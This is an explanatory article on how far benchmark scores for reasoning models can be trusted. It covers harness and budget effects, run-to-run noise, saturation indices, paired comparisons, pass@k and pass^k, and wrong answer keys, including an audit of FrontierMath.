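# How reliable are benchmark scores for reasoning models, and what can human evaluation add?

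## How a reasoning benchmark produces a score, and what the score is used to claim

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Reinforcement learning means, roughly, letting the model make many attempts and strengthening whatever led to the successful ones. Developers and their customers mostly compare these models by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, and the result is usually one number, such as 82% on a set of science questions. People then cite that number to support much larger claims: that the model reasons well, that it will be useful in a laboratory or a law firm, that next year's version will be able to do some particular task, or that it is safe to rely on.

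### Answering at once and reasoning first

A language model without this training starts answering immediately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and then justified it line by line (a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee). A reasoning model went through the lines first, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the correct answer, a coffee bean. Its intermediate text, the chain of thought, is still somewhat muddled. At one point it treats the pencil and the candle as good fits because two of the clues have little to do with them, which should count against them.

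The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a detailed account of how such a model comes about in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an experimental version, R1-Zero, its researchers gathered problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check, and had the model attempt each one 16 times. Each attempt $i$ earned a reward $r_i$, and the training step then computed

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

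to settle how far to make that attempt more or less probable in future. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The successes get $A \approx 1.7$ and the failures about $-0.6$, so the model shifts towards the kind of text that the four successes contained. A second reward of equal weight concerned only layout: the reasoning had to stand between one pair of markers and the answer between another. No part of the reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

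R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (word fragments), though nobody instructed it to write at length. The responses also began to include checking and backtracking. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a number, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The training exercise thus has the same form as the usual benchmark item. The model receives a problem and gives a short answer, which a program checks. Reasoning models should therefore appear strongest on tests of that form.

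### One question, followed through a test

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, is about as simple in format as reasoning benchmarks get. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks independently of the developers, has used it to show how many parts of the testing process can change a score.

The question first goes into a harness, the software around the model that sets its prompts, tools, number of attempts and budget during a test. For GPQA-Diamond the harness is little more than a template, but hardly any two groups use the same one. OpenAI has one library with a prompt to think step by step and finish with a line containing the word "Answer" and a letter, and another with a prompt to give just the letter. The libraries also have different default temperatures, from 0 to 1, which control how random the choice of each next token is.

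The model then produces its chain of reasoning. Each token is usually chosen partly at random, so the same model can reason differently about the same question on two runs and give different letters. A small program searches the output for the letter, usually by matching a text pattern, and compares it with the answer key. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, including a response that was cut off too early. Epoch AI found that some hosting companies cut responses off below the limit they advertise. This is particularly risky for reasoning models, since gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, needs a limit above 32,000 tokens to run properly on these questions.

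Evaluators usually repeat the whole run 8 to 32 times and take the average. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs, where $a_{ik}$ is the letter the program extracted for question $i$ in run $k$ and $c_i$ is the letter in the key,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_{ik}=c_i].$$

The repeats reduce the random variation that comes from sampling reasoning chains, but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions. If the 198 questions are a random draw from a larger pool, a score of 82% can have a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points either way. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature for gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and with so few questions the group could not distinguish those differences from chance.

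The harness matters more for agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software, and each repair is marked by running tests on the code. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on this benchmark. Token budgets matter as much. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of that range. The computing resources of the test machine also affect results. Anthropic found that on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, tight resource limits favour efficient code, while generous ones favour brute force.

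OpenAI advises describing a result of this kind as performance under that harness and budget. Strictly, this applies to any benchmark score. The 82% describes a model in a particular set-up, and two companies that report scores on the same benchmark may have run rather different tests.

### Why the answer is nearly always short

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual design of a reasoning benchmark. The tasks are text only, the output is easy to grade, a human expert can finish each task within several hours, and experts still do better than the models.

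The need for easy grading shapes the rest of a benchmark's design, mostly because there are so many responses to grade. Sixteen runs of one model on GPQA-Diamond, a small benchmark, yield 3,168 responses. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 500 hours. A pattern-matching program takes seconds and gives the same result every time. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, while 1.8% relied on human ratings alone.

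The program does not grade the reasoning. The muddled chain about the coffee bean would get full marks, as would a lucky guess among four options, while a careful derivation with a slip in its last line would get none. Bean and colleagues point out that for many abilities, the route to the answer matters as much as the answer. Expert human markers could assess that route.

An opinion piece in Epoch AI's newsletter calls the recipe obsolete, because the best models now score so near the top of GPQA and many tests like it that the scores no longer separate them. It proposes giving up at least one ingredient. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad gave up easy grading when they marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants' work. Epoch AI has given up the superiority of human experts by collecting open mathematical problems that people have tried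 and failed to solve but whose solutions a program can check. The piece also makes a good case for keeping narrow tests of some sort. When an agent fails at a long practical task, a reasoning benchmark can help to show whether the reasoning was at fault.

### From a score to a claim

This style of testing began as a response to overclaiming. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace it to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had funded AI through years of grand promises and wanted to know whether the field had made any progress. In the late 1980s the agency adopted the Common Task Framework, which consists of a concrete problem, public data for building a system, and held-back data for scoring it. The leading AI systems did embarrassingly badly on the first such test of speech recognition, in 1987, as Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To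 Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts, and in 2012 the image benchmark ImageNet launched the boom in deep learning. Koch and Peterson, whose argument appears in the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), blame the format for a scientific "monoculture" in which the safest career move is to improve a proven method slightly. Freiesleben and Zezulka also find it ironic that a method designed to steer researchers away from claims about general intelligence is now used to support such claims.

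They propose treating every such claim as an inference with its assumptions written out. They write this as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that the measurement $M$ yields the inference $I$ only together with the assumptions $A$. People commonly base the following claims on a reasoning model's score.

| Claim | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| It scored 82% on this set | The answer key is right, and the grader reads the answers correctly |
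| It would score about 82% on new questions of the same kind | The model has not met the questions before; they are a fair and large enough sample |
| It reasons well | The questions demand reasoning, and success does not come from something else |
| It will do well at work | The work resembles the test in its tasks, tools, length and standard of success |
| Its successor will do X | Whatever drove past scores will continue, and the test will still measure the same thing |
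| It can be trusted | The model behaves outside tests as it does in them, and its aims are acceptable |

Freiesleben and Zezulka use an analogy from the educational theorist Michael Kane, who compares such steps to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the conclusion can fail too, however sound the other steps are.

When researchers rebuilt ImageNet with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also held up well on other image collections. A claim that one model beats another may therefore hold on new questions even when the models' exact scores do not. Language models are a harder case, because their training data cover so much of the internet that they may include the test questions. A benchmark's questions can also be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, which contestants sit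 without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on AIME would not predict performance on larger numbers.

The claim that a high-scoring model reasons well depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The concept comes from psychology, where testers faced the same problem with traits that nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. But the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a model can fail at either even when its reasoning is sound.

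Their review suggests that benchmark builders seldom establish this. Of the 445 papers, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. Most papers defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Its reviewers also agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Neither limitation is likely to explain the low 16.0% figure, because checking whether a paper reports error bars takes little judgement.

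*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests construct validity empirically with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, and the benchmarks measure them, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

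An explanation more favorable to the benchmarks is that knowledge and reasoning may rise together in present models, and the benchmarks track both accurately. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor before comparing. Even then, a buyer could not tell from a high score on a "reasoning" test whether the model had worked out the answers or knew more to begin with.

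There is less evidence that high benchmark scores translate into useful work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well under controlled conditions and worse in practice. In one small example, R1-Zero beat the average human entrant at AIME but was poor at writing, which DeepSeek attributed to the narrow focus of its training.

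Claims about future models can be wrong because they assume that rising scores will keep rising, which is the more familiar error, or because they treat a low score as a limit. Freiesleben and Zezulka give an example of the second error from sociology. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 submitted models tried to predict outcomes such as school grades at age 15 from years of survey data. The best score for grades was 0.19, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. That result would show that lives are unpredictable only if the models were varied enough, the data plentiful enough and the relevant facts in the survey. Later interviews with some of the families revealed influences that the survey had missed. With a reasoning model, one would also have to rule out a poor harness and a small budget.

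Showing that a model can be trusted takes different evidence from showing that it reasons well, since a capable model can put its ability to bad use. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and recommend reporting separately on what a model can do, how robustly it behaves and what its developer discloses, instead of giving a single safety score. Of these three, methods for assessing how robustly a model behaves are the least settled. OpenAI's playbook matches harnesses to claims about capability, safeguards and comparisons between models, but it leaves open how outside evaluators should test for misalignment.

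## When the best models can no longer be told apart

Buyers often use benchmarks to choose between models, and developers often use them to show that a new model beats the old one. Scores can show which model is better only if they differ by more than chance would produce, and at the top of many leaderboards they no longer do.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models, though they have also used the word for other things, such as models reaching human level or scores passing some round number. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice, which may be below 100% because some stored answers are wrong. If the scores are indistinguishable for some other reason, the benchmark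 has stagnated. For example, a hard test on which five models all score around 40% has stagnated, and a new type of model might well spread the scores out again. The definition leaves out human performance because two models can both beat the experts and still differ clearly from each other.

### An index of saturation

To turn this into a number, Akhtar and colleagues take the scores of the five best models on a benchmark with $n$ questions, from $s_1$ for the best down to $s_5$, and compute

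$$\mathrm{SE}(s)=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n^{\alpha}}},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(s_1)^2+\mathrm{SE}(s_5)^2}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}.$$

SE is the standard error, roughly how much a score would typically change if the builders had picked a different set of equally good questions. The normalised score range, $R$, is the gap between first and fifth place divided by the noise in that gap. The index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and it drops quickly towards 0 as the gap grows. An index of 0.9 or more counts as "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as "high", 0.3 to 0.7 as "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 as "low", and anything smaller as "very low".

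Akhtar and colleagues set the exponent $\alpha$ to 0.5, whereas the textbook formula uses 1. This replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a test of 400 questions counts as a test of 20. They did this because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using the full number would make the biggest ones look unsaturated almost regardless of the scores.

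The choice matters a great deal. Suppose that the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on 400 questions:

| | $\alpha = 0.5$ (their default) | $\alpha = 1$ (textbook) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 20 | 400 |
| Standard error of the gap | 7.5 points | 1.7 points |
| $R$ | 0.27 | 1.19 |
| $S$ | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Label | very high | low |

The same two scores land near opposite ends of the scale, but in neither column can a buyer conclude that the models differ. By the usual 95% standard, which Akhtar and colleagues also adopt, a gap counts as real only if $R$ exceeds 1.96, and both columns fall short. The label "low saturation" is misleading because $R=1.96$ corresponds to an $S$ of about 0.02, so first and fifth place are statistically indistinguishable across nearly the whole "low" band.

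The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by how close the top models' scores are than for deciding whether a particular benchmark can still distinguish those models. In a sensitivity check, Akhtar and colleagues changed $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1. The ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept their label.

The index also leaves out the half of the definition that concerns the ceiling. It treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. Five models bunched at 40% can therefore get as high an index as five bunched at 95%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that they often cannot distinguish stagnation from saturation because they lack good estimates of the noise and the true ceiling.

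### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from 61 reports by the large developers and from widely cited papers, then narrowed the list to 60 text-only tests with usable leaderboards. Subject to the cautions above, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high band.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but in a regression that included all the benchmark properties studied, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Popularity added little once age was included.

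The finding about the number of questions follows partly from the formula for $S$, which includes $n$, so a larger test gets a lower index from exactly the same scores. Still, more questions do make it possible to detect smaller differences between models. In the example above, the test would need about 1,080 questions instead of 400 for a two-point gap to reach the 95% standard.

More surprisingly, private tests were about as saturated as public ones, even though benchmark builders often keep questions private so that models cannot train on them. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything short of an enormous effect. The evidence on answer format is stronger, with 31 benchmarks that had open-ended answers faring no better than 28 with closed ones such as multiple choice. Tests in several languages seemed more durable, but they were 16 months younger on average,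 and the advantage disappeared when Akhtar and colleagues accounted for age. Tests written by experts did seem to last longer than others of a similar age.

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, use a much cruder rule and count a benchmark as surpassed once a model has scored 80%. They examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their own models, and found that 27 had been surpassed. Fifteen of the other 25 dated from 2025. Their counts do not quite support their conclusion that models had surpassed nearly all the older benchmarks. The remaining ten dated from before 2025, so models had surpassed at most 27 of the 37 older benchmarks.

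A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but it does not compare models with each other. A test counts as surpassed if the leaders score 82% and 91%, even though it may separate them very well, and as open if every model is stuck at 70%. Deveci and Ataman observe that companies tend to report a benchmark less often, or drop it, once their models score highly on it. Different companies also report different benchmarks, so a buyer may find few recent ones with scores for every model under consideration.

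### The same model, run again

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives names to the two kinds of random variation in a score: prediction noise, from the model's sampling, and data noise, from the choice of questions. Their variances add up:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}.$$

Prediction noise can be very large on the small mathematics contests that developers like to quote. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of chance choices. Scores on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each, varied by up to 15 points. The paper describes the variation of 5 to 15 points as a standard deviation, which cannot be quite right, because 30 independent right-or-wrong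 answers have a standard deviation of at most about 9 points, and the values in the paper's own results table are mostly between 3 and 8. The 15 points are presumably the gap between a model's best and worst runs. That is still large compared with the gains of a few points that people use the test to announce.

Some reported gains are not statistically significant when the tests are repeated. The Open-RS team further trained a small DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning and reported improvements of 10% to 15% on several mathematics tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the models ten times on AIME 2024, the original model averaged 28.7% and the three Open-RS versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, with standard deviations of about 5 to 8 points. None of the differences was significant. Repeated runs did confirm progress for DeepScaleR, another model trained from the same starting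 point, which averaged 37.0% and kept a clear lead on other tests too. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for a test this small.

More recent measurements suggest that averaging over repeated attempts reduces the variation in scores but does not eliminate it. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), each score is an average over eight attempts per question, yet the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 with one seed and 42.9% with another. On HMMT, another mathematics contest, its scores ranged from 20.4% to 27.1%. Pooling four contests reduced the spread to 1.3 points. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports standard deviations over eight runs of under 5% on AIME, under 2% on GPQA and under 0.5% on its other tests, most of which are much larger.

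*DERELAB* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. It introduces a benchmark for defeasible reasoning, where a new fact may overturn an earlier conclusion. A program generates the questions, so fresh sets are easy to produce. Eight models took 20 different sets at the easy level, and the intraclass correlation, an agreement statistic with a maximum of 1, was 0.949. But this statistic is high whenever the differences between models are large compared with the differences between sets. Eight models of quite different strength can easily produce a high value, so a high value doesn't show that the test can separate two close leaders.

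Most of the alarming figures come from small models and should not be applied directly to the strongest ones. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of getting it right. This is largest at 50% and almost zero near 100%, so the scores of a model that solves nearly everything will vary less. But the room for improvement shrinks faster than the noise. With 30 questions and one attempt at each, models near 95% would have to differ by about 11 points to meet the usual standard for statistical significance. Only 5 points remain between 95% and a perfect score, so a contest of that size cannot establish that any model is better than one already at 95%.

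Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token, does not remove the randomness in practice. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models 30 times each on six tasks. They also varied the temperature for some set-ups, and the scores at zero were often as scattered as those at 0.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that low-level optimisations in the software that runs the model may be one source of the remaining variation.

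All this is more likely to change a ranking when the models are close. On a set of questions that require several facts, Potatmitis and colleagues found that o4-mini beat its nearest rival, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 88% of paired runs. A single run of each would therefore fail to put the better model ahead about one time in eight. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.76 across the whole suite and the next model 0.65, and rerunning is unlikely to reverse that order.

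Agents' scores also vary between runs, because one early decision can send a long task in a different direction. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, from three models in two harnesses. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. They warn that published improvements of two or three points may be noise. Those scores are averages over hundreds of tasks, and scores on a single task can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, describes a task on which three runs from the same starting state scored from 0.000 to 0.679. On an expense claim, a Qwen model got 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

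### Differences that repetition cannot average away

Repeated runs can reduce the effect of chance on a score. Differences in test conditions shift the score in the same direction every time, so repeating the test under the same conditions doesn't remove that bias.

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured these effects in small models. Changing the temperature moved average scores by up to 15%. The same model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8% across five computing clusters with different graphics processors. When they swapped one standard testing package for another, DeepSeek's small model stayed at 26.6%, but S1.1-7B fell from 22.2% to 17.7%. Evaluators also differ in how long they let a model reason. Most of the published AIME results they compiled were obtained with a limit of 32,768 tokens, but some with a limit of about 3,000. Even with the larger limit, responses that came close to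 it were almost always wrong.

The computing resources of the test machine can affect an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the least and the most resources, while the companies at the top of such leaderboards are often only a few points apart. Epoch AI accordingly lists Terminal-Bench results by combination of model and agent software. It notes that some of this software adjusts how much the model reasons in ways that an evaluator cannot correct or even see clearly.

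Published scores are not arbitrary. When Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs, most matched closely, and systematic exaggeration was rare. But GPQA is a simple question-and-answer test that needs little setup, so the same may not be true of scores for agents.

Cost is one reason evaluators of agents seldom repeat their runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of one public leaderboard at $40,000, for 21,730 attempts by 9 models on 9 benchmarks. Running every attempt ten times would cost about $400,000. Academic groups understandably run their agents once, but their error bars should reflect the uncertainty of a single run.

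### Comparing models question by question

A paired comparison can recover some of the lost resolution without new test questions. Two models usually answer the same questions, and Wang points out that the same ones tend to be hard for models of similar strength. The saturation index does not account for this overlap and treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. A paired comparison does, by using only the questions on which the two models' results differ.

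On 400 questions, the earlier scores of 95% and 93% mean that the better model misses 20 and the other misses 28. If 18 of the missed questions are the same for both models, exactly one model got each of 12 other questions right, and the better model got 10 of those. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the lead is significant at the usual 5% level. If the models share only 12 misses, the split is 16 to 8, which chance would match or exceed about 15% of the time, so the lead is not significant. A leaderboard that publishes only the totals doesn't show which case applies.

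According to Wang, two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must be 11 points apart for the difference to be significant in an unpaired analysis. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model from different points in training. Unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. Pairing made one version's lead slightly significant, at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging the results over five neighbouring points in training raised it to 3.5.

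So a benchmark with a high saturation index may still show which model is ahead, if somebody publishes the models' answers to individual questions. Those answers are not enough for a 30-question contest, because repeating the contest does not remove data noise. The exception is a test where only the particular questions matter, such as a list of important open problems in mathematics, so nobody needs to generalise to other questions. A lead can also be established with great confidence and still be too small for any user to notice.

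### What an average of 97% leaves out

The average score over repeated attempts can be the same for two different kinds of model. One might have a 97% chance of getting any question right, while another always gets the same 97 out of 100 questions right and always fails the other three. A user of the second model could learn what to avoid, but the first might fail on any question.

Two further measures pull them apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. For a question that the model gets right with probability $p$, independently each time,

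$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

With $p=0.97$ and four attempts, pass@4 is almost 100%, while pass^4 is $0.97^4 \approx 0.89$. The model with three fixed blind spots scores 97% on both. Pass@k suits tasks where someone can recognise the right answer among several, such as a proof that a program can check. Pass^k better reflects the experience of someone who uses the model repeatedly without checking its answers. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting both for agents, as an optimistic and a pessimistic bound.

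Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this difference. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 elementary prompts in 136 families, each made up of four close variants of one task. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts. When a model had to be consistently right across a whole family, the same five averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). On the most lenient measure, family pass@4, all five reached 100%, so they were evidently able to do these tasks but did not do them every time.

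Most of the fall from 97% to 86% is what a 3% error rate would produce across four independent answers, which would all be right about 89% of the time. The strict score is useful because it expresses that error rate in terms that matter to someone who needs every answer to be right. It also separates the leading models more widely, with the top five spanning twelve points instead of the roughly two points on single attempts. If each prompt or family is treated as one independent item, the highest and lowest of the five are roughly 1.9 standard errors apart on single attempts and 2.9 on the strict score, even though there are only a quarter as many families as prompts.

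The way Kelly and colleagues chose their prompts limits what their results can show about easy tasks in general. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The error rate on a random sample of easy requests should therefore be lower. Visual perception also accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbols. Because the exam largely tests visual perception, the leading models are probably more dependable at text-only reasoning than the headline figure implies.

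Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues had already tested models for perfection on easy material in *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*. They objected to the habit of retiring a benchmark at around 95% and blaming the remaining mistakes on bad questions. They removed wrong answers and ambiguous wording from ten existing benchmarks as carefully as they could, and called the results platinum benchmarks. A reliable model should score 100% on them. The leading models of the time still failed on simple tasks, which the noise in the original benchmarks had hidden. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, but the platinum benchmarks show that old, supposedly exhausted benchmarks can still be useful if people clean them.

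### Saturation as mastery

When the best models all score near the top of a valid test, the natural explanation is that they have mastered the task, which is not a fault in the test. Akhtar and colleagues say that saturation is neutral, and becomes a problem only when it comes from poor resolution instead of mastery. They also cite work by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues in which models became much less sensitive to small changes in a test as it became saturated. We would expect this if high scores reflected solid ability.

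A comparison across subjects gives the reply some further support. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the saturation index separately to different types of task. The saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks were saturated well below the maximum, as were tests of ambiguous question answering. Majumdar's explanation is that every task has a reliability ceiling,

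$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the desired output and $I(X;Y)$ is the part of it that the prompt resolves. (This $R^*$ has nothing to do with the score range $R$ above.) An arithmetic problem determines its answer completely, so $R^*=1$. A request for a moving poem leaves out what moves this particular reader. More information in the prompt can raise the ceiling for some tasks, but where the standard is a matter of taste, part of the gap is permanent.

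On this account, models whose scores cluster near 100% on a mathematics test have plausibly mastered it, while a cluster at 70% on a writing test may mean that the test has nothing left to measure. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because a low plateau could equally come from an erratic grader or from a weakness that all current models share but a future one might overcome.

Whether a near-perfect score counts as mastery also depends on how the model is used. A score of 97% is good enough for a student who wants help with one problem. But a company that sends a model a thousand invoices a day without checking the results should expect about thirty mistakes daily, if its invoices are as easy as the test. The argument that high scores show mastery is a good response to the complaint that benchmarks have become useless for measuring progress, but it is a rather weak reason to stop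 testing the task.

Benchmark maintainers are revising their tests to keep ahead of the models. According to the release notes for Terminal-Bench 4.0, its maintainers removed saturated tasks and set new limits on time, processors and memory, following Anthropic's method of first running each task with ample resources. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, now has a rolling version that corrects some questions and replaces some of the easy ones with harder ones. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page suggests that researchers move to this version once the leading models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. Such revisions separate the models' scores again, but scores on the new version can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. In a discussion among Epoch AI staff, one participant said it used to be "too easy" to make a benchmark on which models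 initially scored zero. He called it "a fine trade-off" that benchmark makers now have to be cleverer and sometimes guess wrong about what models can already do.

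## Wrong answer keys and faulty automatic graders

When the best models all score a little below 100%, readers cannot tell from the scores alone whether the missing points come from questions the models cannot answer or from questions where the answer key is wrong. In 2026, Epoch AI and OpenAI rechecked three benchmarks they had built or recommended and found errors in a much larger share of the questions than earlier checks had suggested.

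### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose that a model gives the correct answer to a share $a$ of the questions, that a share $e$ of the keys are wrong, and that the model's answer matches a wrong key with probability $m$. If wrong keys are no more common on hard questions than on easy ones, the expected score is

$$s = a(1-e) + em.$$

A model that answers 90% of questions correctly scores 81% on a benchmark with 10% wrong keys if its answers never match a wrong key ($m=0$). In practice $m$ is usually small, because only the model's mistakes can match a wrong key. On a four-option test where those mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, $m$ is $(1-a)/3$, where $a$ is the model's true accuracy. Here that is about 3%, which raises the score only to 81.3%. A model whose training data included the answer key could match the wrong keys far more often.

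With $m$ near zero, the errors multiply every model's score by the same factor, $1-e$. The ranking survives and the gaps shrink slightly, so a buyer who only wants to know which model is better loses little. But individual failures become much harder to interpret. The program marks the model wrong on a share $1-a+ae$ of the questions, and on a share $ae$ the model was actually right. The fraction of apparent failures that are really correct answers is therefore

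$$f = \frac{ae}{1-a+ae}.$$

With 10% wrong keys, this gives:

| True accuracy | Observed score | Apparent failures that were correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 90% | 81% | 47% |
| 99% | 89% | 91% |

Wrong answer keys hardly matter for a weak model. But a developer who reviews the 99% model's failures to see what it still needs to learn will mostly find mistakes in the key.

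Wrong keys also make the top models harder to tell apart. On 400 questions, the standard error of a score is about 0.7 points near 98% but 1.6 points near 88%, so wrong keys that lower the top scores add noise as well as bias. Comparing two models question by question avoids most of this noise, because both fail on the same bad questions, which cancel out of the difference between their scores.

### The FrontierMath audit

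FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with professional mathematicians. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. The answers are objects such as very large integers, which a program can check. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, put the chance of guessing correctly below 1%. So $m$ should be close to zero, and a model should nearly always lose the point when the key is wrong.

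Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the benchmark's technical report describes a second review of 35 problems that found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions. The wrong answers alone give an error rate of roughly 1 in 20, but counting missing assumptions as errors too would raise it to as much as 23%.

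Some mistakes persisted in public problems. The first public sample problem, on Artin's primitive root conjecture, contained a meaningless formula. Its author confirmed this after a reader pointed it out in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, and apparently nobody had reported it before. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records another public problem where several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but its author had meant to ask a different one. It also records a fault in the grading program that had denied credit to five OpenAI entries on one Tier 4 problem. That tier has 48 private problems, so each is worth about two percentage points. Epoch AI still had the models' answers and could regrade them.

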